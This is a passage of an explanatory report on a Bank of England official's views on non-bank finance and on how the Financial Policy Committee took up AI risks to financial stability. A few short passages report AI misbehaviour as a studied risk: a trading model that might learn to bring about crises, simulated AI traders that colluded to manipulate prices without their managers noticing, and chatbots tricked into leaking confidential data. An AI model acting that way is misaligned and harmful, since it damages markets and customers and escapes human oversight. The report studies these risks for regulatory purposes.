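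The approach requires the FPC to compare the costs and benefits of its policies in the same units. Benjamin admitted that welfare is hard to measure and that analysts often use GDP instead, but he said the Bank would never choose a policy that it thought would lower long-term growth. This is a bold promise because the benefit of a safety rule is usually a crisis that doesn't happen, and estimates of that benefit vary widely. In this speech he cited an average cost of 60% of GDP for past banking crises. A year later he used a Bank of England figure of around 43% for financial crises.

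Benjamin mentioned AI four times in the speech, always alongside other things. He included it among changes that bring opportunities and "new operational risks", and among technologies that good regulation could help firms adopt safely. He suggested that small businesses that are growing might raise money to invest in it. He also gave AI as an example of the FPC's recent work on identifying risks, which it does before deciding whether to act. He did not return to herding, or to his doubt that sectoral regulation was keeping pace.

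### Getting cash to non-banks

Five weeks later Benjamin spoke at OMFIF, a forum for central banks and investors. In *Getting liquidity where it is needed* (2025), he argued that policymakers should consider two trends together. Non-banks had grown to hold about half of all financial assets. Meanwhile, the Bank was withdrawing the support it had given the economy since 2008, and commercial banks' reserves at the Bank had fallen from a peak of nearly £980 billion to around £680 billion.

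Non-banks cannot hold these reserves and cannot normally borrow from the Bank of England, so in a crisis they turn to commercial banks. They borrow mainly through repos backed by gilts (UK government bonds). The Bank's first system-wide exercise had shown that banks may be unwilling to lend more at such times, which can force funds to sell gilts.

Benjamin wanted reserves to be "neither scarce nor abundant – just ample", with incentives for banks to lend spare cash on instead of hoarding it. He preferred money to reach non-banks through commercial banks, but the Bank had created a facility that lends directly to pension funds, insurers and LDI funds in extreme cases. He announced that the Bank would soon consult on changes to the gilt repo market, including minimum haircuts. He did not mention AI in this speech.

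### Private finance as a source of growth

By November 2025 his tone on private markets had softened. The Financial Services Regulation Committee's *Growth of private markets in the UK following reforms introduced after 2008* (2025) reports that he told the House of Lords private finance had to be a key part of solving the UK's weak productivity. He said it could give companies time to restructure and had, on average, been more patient than bank lending in the financial crisis. His main reservation was that a downturn had yet to test the sector.

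Lord Vaux was unconvinced, and said that a typical private equity firm loads a company with debt, cuts costs and investment, and sells it before the damage shows. Benjamin replied that academic research tended to find that companies improved under private equity. Vaux asked whether they improved before the sale or after it. Benjamin called it a good question but did not answer it.

He did think that private finance could do more for small businesses, perhaps in partnership with the state-owned British Business Bank. His speech *Removing Frictions*, which he later cited on this point, also seems to be about barriers to finance. The Bank of England's *Speeches* feed goes back to mid-April 2026 and does not list the speech, so he probably gave it before then.

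The Lords' chair, Lord Forsyth, asked whether private funds had grown by escaping the rules that bind banks. Benjamin accepted that the funds face fewer requirements, but said that banks, unlike them, can create money. Eight months later he built a speech around this point.

### Why banks need stricter rules

Benjamin (2026) argued in *It's all about the role of money* that everything a central bank does should help money do its three jobs. People use money to store value, to state prices and debts in a common unit, and to pay for things. Low inflation and safe deposits protect the first. The second requires a pound in a bank account to be worth exactly the same as a pound coin. The third requires payments to work and credit to reach the people who can use it, even in a crisis. Benjamin traced the idea to his regional visits, where Bank staff explain to the public what the Bank is for.

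He applied this first to bank capital. Some critics blame high capital requirements for weak lending and slow growth. Benjamin replied that the requirements' long-run costs are limited, while crises are very expensive. He also pointed out that UK banks' returns had recently exceeded their cost of capital, which he took as a sign that the requirements were not holding back lending. That evidence is weaker than he implied, since lenders can also earn more when credit is scarce. His better evidence was that bank lending had increased and that the FPC had found no sign of banks restricting it to protect their capital. He supported changing rules that had unintended effects, such as parts of the leverage ratio that penalised domestic lending more than other countries' rules did. But he thought removing the particular barriers that keep money from young, productive firms would do more for growth.

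He then asked whether private credit funds and other non-bank lenders should face the same kind of regulation as banks. When a bank lends a customer £100,000, it adds £100,000 to the customer's account. Nobody else's balance goes down, so there is more money in the economy. A private credit fund has to raise the £100,000 from investors, so its loan moves existing money from one account to another.

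If the bank fails, its customers could lose money that they regard as cash, whereas the fund's investors would lose an investment whose value they knew could fall. Benjamin concluded that banks should face stricter rules and have privileges, including direct access to loans from the Bank of England. He accepted that non-banks could still harm the economy, for instance if private funds stopped financing the companies that depend on them. He gave this risk as a reason for the Bank's current exercise on private markets.

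### Limits on hedge fund leverage

Hedge funds, which often borrow many times their own money, are the harder case. They used to lend more cash than they borrowed in the gilt repo market. By 25 June 2026 they were net borrowers of around £85 billion, according to the Bank of England's *Gilt edged resilience*. Sarah Breeden, to whom Benjamin reports, was also worried. The day before his speech, Bulusu (2026) reported her view that the funds' larger role made both distress and gilt market disruption more likely, in *BoE’s Sarah Breeden outlines challenges in building resilient gilt repo market*.

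The argument for a direct limit is that funds that have borrowed less have less to sell when lenders want their money back. A limit on each fund's total borrowing would also catch funds that escape notice by spreading their debts across several banks, as Archegos did.

Benjamin opposed such limits. Hedge funds do not issue anything that people use as money, so the failure of one fund concerns its owners and investors. Its lenders might lose money too, but bank capital and stress tests exist to deal with that. He also doubted that a limit would work, because hedge funds run global portfolios and can move their borrowing between strategies. A fund that had to cut its total borrowing by £5 billion could make the whole cut in US shares and keep its whole bet on gilts.

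The second of these points is much stronger than the first. Supporters of limits are mainly worried about many funds selling gilts at once, which can happen whether or not anyone uses hedge fund shares as money. LDI funds did not issue money either, and in 2022 the Bank had to buy bonds because of them. The FPC then recommended a minimum level of resilience for those funds. Benjamin had listed this among the FPC's successes in the questionnaire. In the speech he allowed for rules on particular types of firm whose weaknesses are directly tied to core funding markets, such as money market funds. His only explanation for why hedge funds with £85 billion of gilt repo borrowing fall outside that exception was that the rules would miss their target.

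His alternative is to regulate the activity, whoever carries it out. One option is for more gilt repos to go through a clearing house, which stands between the two sides of a trade and collects collateral. Only about a third did so in 2024. The other is a minimum haircut on the rest. A 2% haircut on all £85 billion of the hedge funds' borrowing, for example, would require them to put up about £1.7 billion of their own money, and they couldn't avoid this by cutting back in another market. Benjamin said that "doing nothing is not an option" and that, although the markets had become more resilient, the improvement was not yet permanent.

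Minimum haircuts have support elsewhere. In the Bank of England's *FSR press conference transcript December 2025* (2025), a reporter cited a call by the head of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, to end zero haircuts for hedge funds, and asked how far the UK could act alone. The question raises a difficulty for Benjamin's approach, because funds that can move borrowing between strategies may also be able to move it between countries.

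Near the end of the speech, Benjamin listed "technological advances" among the developments that would raise new policy questions, along with digital money and the growth of non-banks. He said policymakers should judge them all by whether they help or hinder money's three jobs. He did not mention AI. The Bank of England lists his next speech, *A unique vantage point*, as given at a derivatives forum on 1 October 2026. He had used the same phrase in the questionnaire, about what he had learned from supervising investment banks.

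## How AI came onto the Financial Policy Committee's agenda

In December 2023 Benjamin told MPs that the FPC would consider AI the following year. By then UK regulators had been working on AI for more than a year, mostly in relation to individual firms. In October 2023 the Bank, the PRA and the FCA published a summary of the replies to their 2022 discussion paper. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, recalled that many respondents saw no regulatory barriers to using AI safely, though the replies also included concerns about firms' growing use of outside models and data. Benjamin was still an executive director at the PRA that October, but nothing specific links him to the summary.

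Three other members of the FPC, Jonathan Hall, Randall Kroszner and Sarah Breeden, gave speeches on AI in 2024. In May, Hall argued at the University of Exeter that a market full of autonomous AI traders might take in information better than one run by people, but cope worse with shocks. In October, Breeden said in Hong Kong that the features that make AI useful can also make it risky, and discussed whether stress tests could help. Benjamin's speeches that year were about private equity and collateral.

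### The April 2025 report

The committee set out its collective view of AI in April 2025, in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus: Artificial intelligence in the financial system*. The report lists Benjamin as a committee member. His staff presumably did much of the work, but the report does not credit any of it to him or to them.

The FPC identified four ways AI could threaten the financial system. The first is through the main decisions of banks and insurers, such as whom to lend to and what to charge. Some lenders already used older kinds of AI to screen and score applicants, and insurers used AI widely to set prices. If many firms built their models from the same free software component and it contained an error, they would all misjudge the same risk. They might lend too cheaply for years, then all take losses and cut lending together. The FPC compared this to the period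 before 2008, when many firms mispriced the same debts.

The second channel is trading, and the third is reliance on a few AI suppliers. If a bank uses an outside model to deal with customers and the model goes down, the bank may be unable to make urgent payments, and customers can't turn to competitors that use the same model. The FPC cited the events of July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted computers worldwide, affecting some banking and payment services. A law passed in 2023 lets the Treasury designate suppliers as "critical third parties", which brings them under the regulators' oversight, and the FPC thought that some AI companies might eventually qualify.

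The fourth channel is cyber attacks. Criminals can use AI to write more convincing fraudulent messages or find weaknesses in software. A bank's own AI is also a new target. For instance, criminals might corrupt the data a model learns from, or trick a customer-facing chatbot into revealing confidential information. But banks can also use AI to detect attacks, so the FPC considered the overall effect uncertain.

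The figures in the report came from a 2024 survey by the Bank and the FCA. Firms said 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Around half of the firms said they had only a "partial understanding" of the AI they used.

### From shared models to forced sales

In trading, the FPC's main systemic concern was herding. It starts when funds buy the same few models, train their own models on the same data, or independently arrive at similar designs. The models then tend to find the same opportunities, so the funds end up with similar positions, and no fund knows how many others share its own. Many also borrow to invest, which makes crowded trades dangerous.

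Suppose ten funds each hold £100m of the same bond, bought with £10m of their own money and £90m of borrowed money. Their lenders don't let them hold more than ten times their own money. If the price falls by 2%, each fund loses £2m and has £8m of its own money left, so it can hold only £80m of bonds. Its bonds are now worth £98m, so it must sell £18m of them.

If each £100m of sales lowers the price by 1%, the funds' combined sales of £180m lower it by another 1.8%. The funds lose more of their own money and have to sell again. By the time the selling stops, the price is about 6.4% below where it started and each fund has lost about half of its own money. If only one of the ten funds had held the bond, the price would have fallen by about 2.2% in total.

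This can happen without AI, and much the same thing happened to LDI funds in 2022. The FPC acknowledged that herding was an old problem, which it already studied through exercises such as the first SWES. AI could make it worse by leading more funds to take the same position and then react to a shock in the same way.

There are also reasons to think that it won't. The FPC's staff had spoken to high-frequency traders and hedge funds, which mostly built their own models and had not found one technique that beat the others. AI might also help funds manage their risks, so that fewer of them are unprepared for a fall in prices. And if investment managers use it to tailor portfolios to each client, those portfolios could become less alike. I put less weight on the first point than on the other two, since models built separately can still be trained on the same price history.

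The FPC also raised the possibility that a trading model might learn that it makes more money in a crisis and act to bring one about, or that several models might manipulate prices together without their human managers intending or noticing it. There is some evidence for the second possibility. A Wharton School study found that simulated AI programs trading with each other could gradually come to manipulate prices without communicating, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

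### What the committee decided to do

In April 2025, the FPC planned to monitor AI through the survey, conversations with traders, information from supervisors and a new AI Consortium, and to consider whether a future system-wide exercise should test AI risks. It proposed no new rules, but said it might have to adjust its existing work on borrowing by non-banks if AI increased herding in markets.

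The Bank and the FCA set up the AI Consortium in May 2025 to bring together regulators and people who develop or use AI in finance. Its members study dependence on a few suppliers, how to explain the output of generative AI, and how AI could spread trouble faster between markets. They also study uses such as credit assessment and trading, which are still unusual but could affect financial stability. According to Breeden, the consortium was due to publish a report on its work in 2026.

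Later in 2025 the FPC took up a different question, whether investors were paying too much for AI companies. In its October record it first mentioned the danger that their share prices could fall sharply, and it published an analysis in the December Financial Stability Report. Insurance Journal (2025) listed those valuations among the reasons the Bank thought risks had risen that year, along with risky lending and bets on government bonds made with borrowed money. The December report again named Benjamin as a member of the committee. The committee now had two fairly separate AI problems to follow, because an AI company's shares can crash even if no bank uses its products.

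### The charge of "wait and see"

In a report on AI in financial services, the Treasury Committee accused the Bank of taking a "wait and see" approach. It wanted the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests. It also wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud companies as critical third parties by the end of 2026, and the FPC to use its power of recommendation if the Treasury was too slow.

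Breeden rejected the charge in her letter of 1 April 2026 to Meg Hillier, the committee's chair. She described work going back to 2022, including principles for managing the risks of banks' models, discussions with firms and two cyber attack scenarios that a joint group of authorities and firms had published. She said the Bank was using scenario analysis to explore how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy and markets, and that the results would inform its wider stress tests. The Bank was also working to include AI in tests of firms' cyber defences and operations, she said.

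The Bank was also working with international counterparts to simulate AI agents trading with each other and find out when they herd. The simulations might also show how to prevent herding, for example by changing the objectives firms give their agents to take account of the public interest. This would address the cause of herding, but a firm whose agent held back to protect the financial system could lose money to one whose agent did not.

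In her letter, which does not mention Benjamin, Breeden listed a lot of work by the Bank, but most of it was research, monitoring or guidance. The MPs had asked for tests of how firms would cope, and she gave no date for one. She had discussed the value of AI stress tests in Hong Kong 18 months earlier, and her letter noted that Hall had also discussed it in evidence to the MPs' inquiry. The Treasury had not designated any critical third parties, and she replied that its officials were gathering the evidence they needed for a decision.

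### The spring record and the new priorities

On the same day, the Bank published the FPC's latest assessment, from a meeting Benjamin attended. According to the Bank's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), the committee found little evidence that firms were using advanced AI in ways that threatened the financial system. Firms rarely used it to decide on loans, insurance or trades, partly because they found it too hard to predict and interpret. The FPC warned that this could change quickly, because firms' caution depends on what the technology can do, and better models would change the balance of benefits and drawbacks.

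The committee was most concerned about agentic AI. A firm that lets an agent make payments or trades keeps the savings, but some of the harm, such as more payment fraud or more violent market movements, may fall on others. Firms may therefore adopt agents sooner or more widely than is good for the system, even if each judges its own risks correctly. The committee asked the Bank and the FCA to study agents in payments and financial markets.

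In a speech that June, Breeden discussed how AI agents could change cyber risk, trading and payments, and called for strong policy frameworks, scenario analysis and cooperation, according to Financial Institutions News (2026).

At the March meeting the FPC also agreed its priorities for 2026–2029, which the Bank of England later published. The first is better surveillance of risks, including those from non-banks. The second is to identify and respond to structural changes and emerging risks, "including from technological innovations", geopolitics and threats to operational resilience. The third is to focus more on the financial system's vital services and to support economic growth. None of the three headings mentions AI. The third priority is close to what Benjamin had argued for in his June 2025 speech, but the whole committee agreed it, and the published priorities don't identify who proposed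 it.

### Share prices, debt and cyber attacks

The July 2026 Financial Stability Report, which again lists Benjamin as a member, had a chapter on each of the committee's concerns about AI. By the Bank of England's figures, AI companies made up around half of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, up from about a quarter in 2022. Their share prices rested on forecasts of years of rapid growth, which could prove wrong if the companies ran short of chips or electricity, customers adopted AI slowly, or lenders lost confidence.

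Bank staff estimated that UK output would be 2.2 percentage points lower if US shares fell by 45% over 18 months as investors lost faith in AI. About half of that would come from higher borrowing costs for companies, and about a third from the fall in shares. Banks had shown in earlier stress tests that they could survive worse. However, UK and US government bond markets kept working normally in the scenario, and the Bank acknowledged that the consequences could be more serious if they did not.

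Debt made the problem more urgent. Five technology companies, the "hyperscalers" Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, were paying for much of the new AI infrastructure. They accounted for only 3% of outstanding lower-risk, or investment-grade, US company debt at the end of 2025, but by early May 2026 they had issued over 15% of that year's new debt. In about six months, analysts had raised their forecast of the hyperscalers' capital spending in 2028 from under $600 billion to over $1 trillion.

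The FPC was also concerned about how long AI equipment would last. Much of the debt ran for more than ten years and paid for data centre buildings, which may lose value sooner if they can't house the latest chips. The OECD estimates that private credit's share of the financing for AI investment rose from 9% in 2024 to 34% in 2025. So a fall in the value of AI companies could now spread through the private markets that Benjamin had been warning about since 2023.

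The chapter on cyber attacks dealt with frontier AI, the most capable models. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests such models, had found that the latest ones could carry out multi-step attacks on simulated company networks. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, took just over ten minutes to complete a task that takes a human expert about 12 hours. But nobody was defending the simulated networks, so the tests did not prove that the models could break into a well-guarded bank.

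Defenders' use of these models can also cause problems. AI helped the maker of Firefox fix 423 bugs in a month, around 20 times its normal number. A bank has to check and install such fixes in all the software it uses, and a rushed fix can itself cause an outage. The FPC described three possible futures. In the best, defenders stay ahead but have to repair software constantly. In the middle one, large firms protect themselves, but an attack on a shared supplier disrupts many of them at once. In the worst, attackers get powerful models before firms have adapted, and unfixed weaknesses build up across the sector.

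The committee endorsed a joint statement from May in which the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury told firms to find and fix weaknesses faster and prepare to recover from attacks. It also stressed the importance of putting the critical third parties regime into operation, as the MPs had demanded. Bank staff, whom the report does not name, had begun detailed studies of agents in payments and trading.

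### Autumn 2026

Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026) reported on 3 November that the FPC judged linked shocks to have become more likely and named AI as one of its concerns, along with private credit and borrowing. The committee probably did so at the meeting after June's, which was scheduled for 25 September according to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026).

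In late October the Bank and the FCA published their fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). It found that 86% of firms used AI, according to Jakubowski (2026), in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*. The new questions about agents produced more revealing figures, which Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported:

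| What the agents do | Share of firms with such agents |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% |
| Act within set limits | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

The 2% for broad autonomy can't be compared with the 2% for full autonomy in 2024, because the earlier figure was a share of all uses of AI and the new one is a share of firms. Fewer than a tenth of firms expected to let agents carry out trades within the next year, according to 凤凰网, and JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater did not let AI make trading decisions by itself.

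Reliance on suppliers is already much further along. Outside companies provided 53% of the AI systems that mattered most to firms, as *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) also reported. Three suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms described. Only 24% of firms said they understood these outside systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances that the systems were safe. Only about 100 firms completed the full survey, and they reported on themselves, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, firms have little reason to exaggerate how poorly they understand these systems.

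On 9 November, Andrew Bailey warned that investment in AI could threaten financial stability if markets overestimated the returns, if profits came late or if the public lost trust in the technology, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026).

The FPC met on 19 November, and its second Financial Stability Report of the year came out on 26 November. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reported that the hyperscalers' AI-related bond sales were on course to more than double in 2026, to over $305 billion. Their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceeded $4 trillion. The Bank found it hard to judge how easily they could meet those commitments, because many ran through separate companies with complicated guarantees.

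AI shares had swung sharply in the weeks before the report, and hedge funds had made the swings larger by cutting their borrowing. Other markets were not badly affected, but the Bank warned that in a worse shock, investors who lost money on shares might also sell government bonds. The April 2025 report had described the same kind of forced selling, but set off by AI traders instead of a fall in the value of AI companies.

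The committee also considered how AI agents could affect bank deposits, according to Business Quarter. A customer who hears that a bank is in trouble may take a day to move their savings, but thousands of agents responding to the same news could each do it in seconds. Each agent would be doing what its owner wanted, but the bank and its regulators would have much less time to respond. Some banks had already restricted outside agents' access to customers' accounts. It was still unclear who should compensate a customer if an agent made a bad transaction.

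The FPC thought the use of agents in the most important parts of the system was still limited, and wanted safeguards to grow as firms give agents more powers. The Bank was studying agents that manage investments in simulated markets through Project Logos, which it runs with the Bank for International Settlements. This is probably the simulation work that Breeden described in April. The press accounts of the November report do not attribute any of its conclusions on AI to Benjamin.
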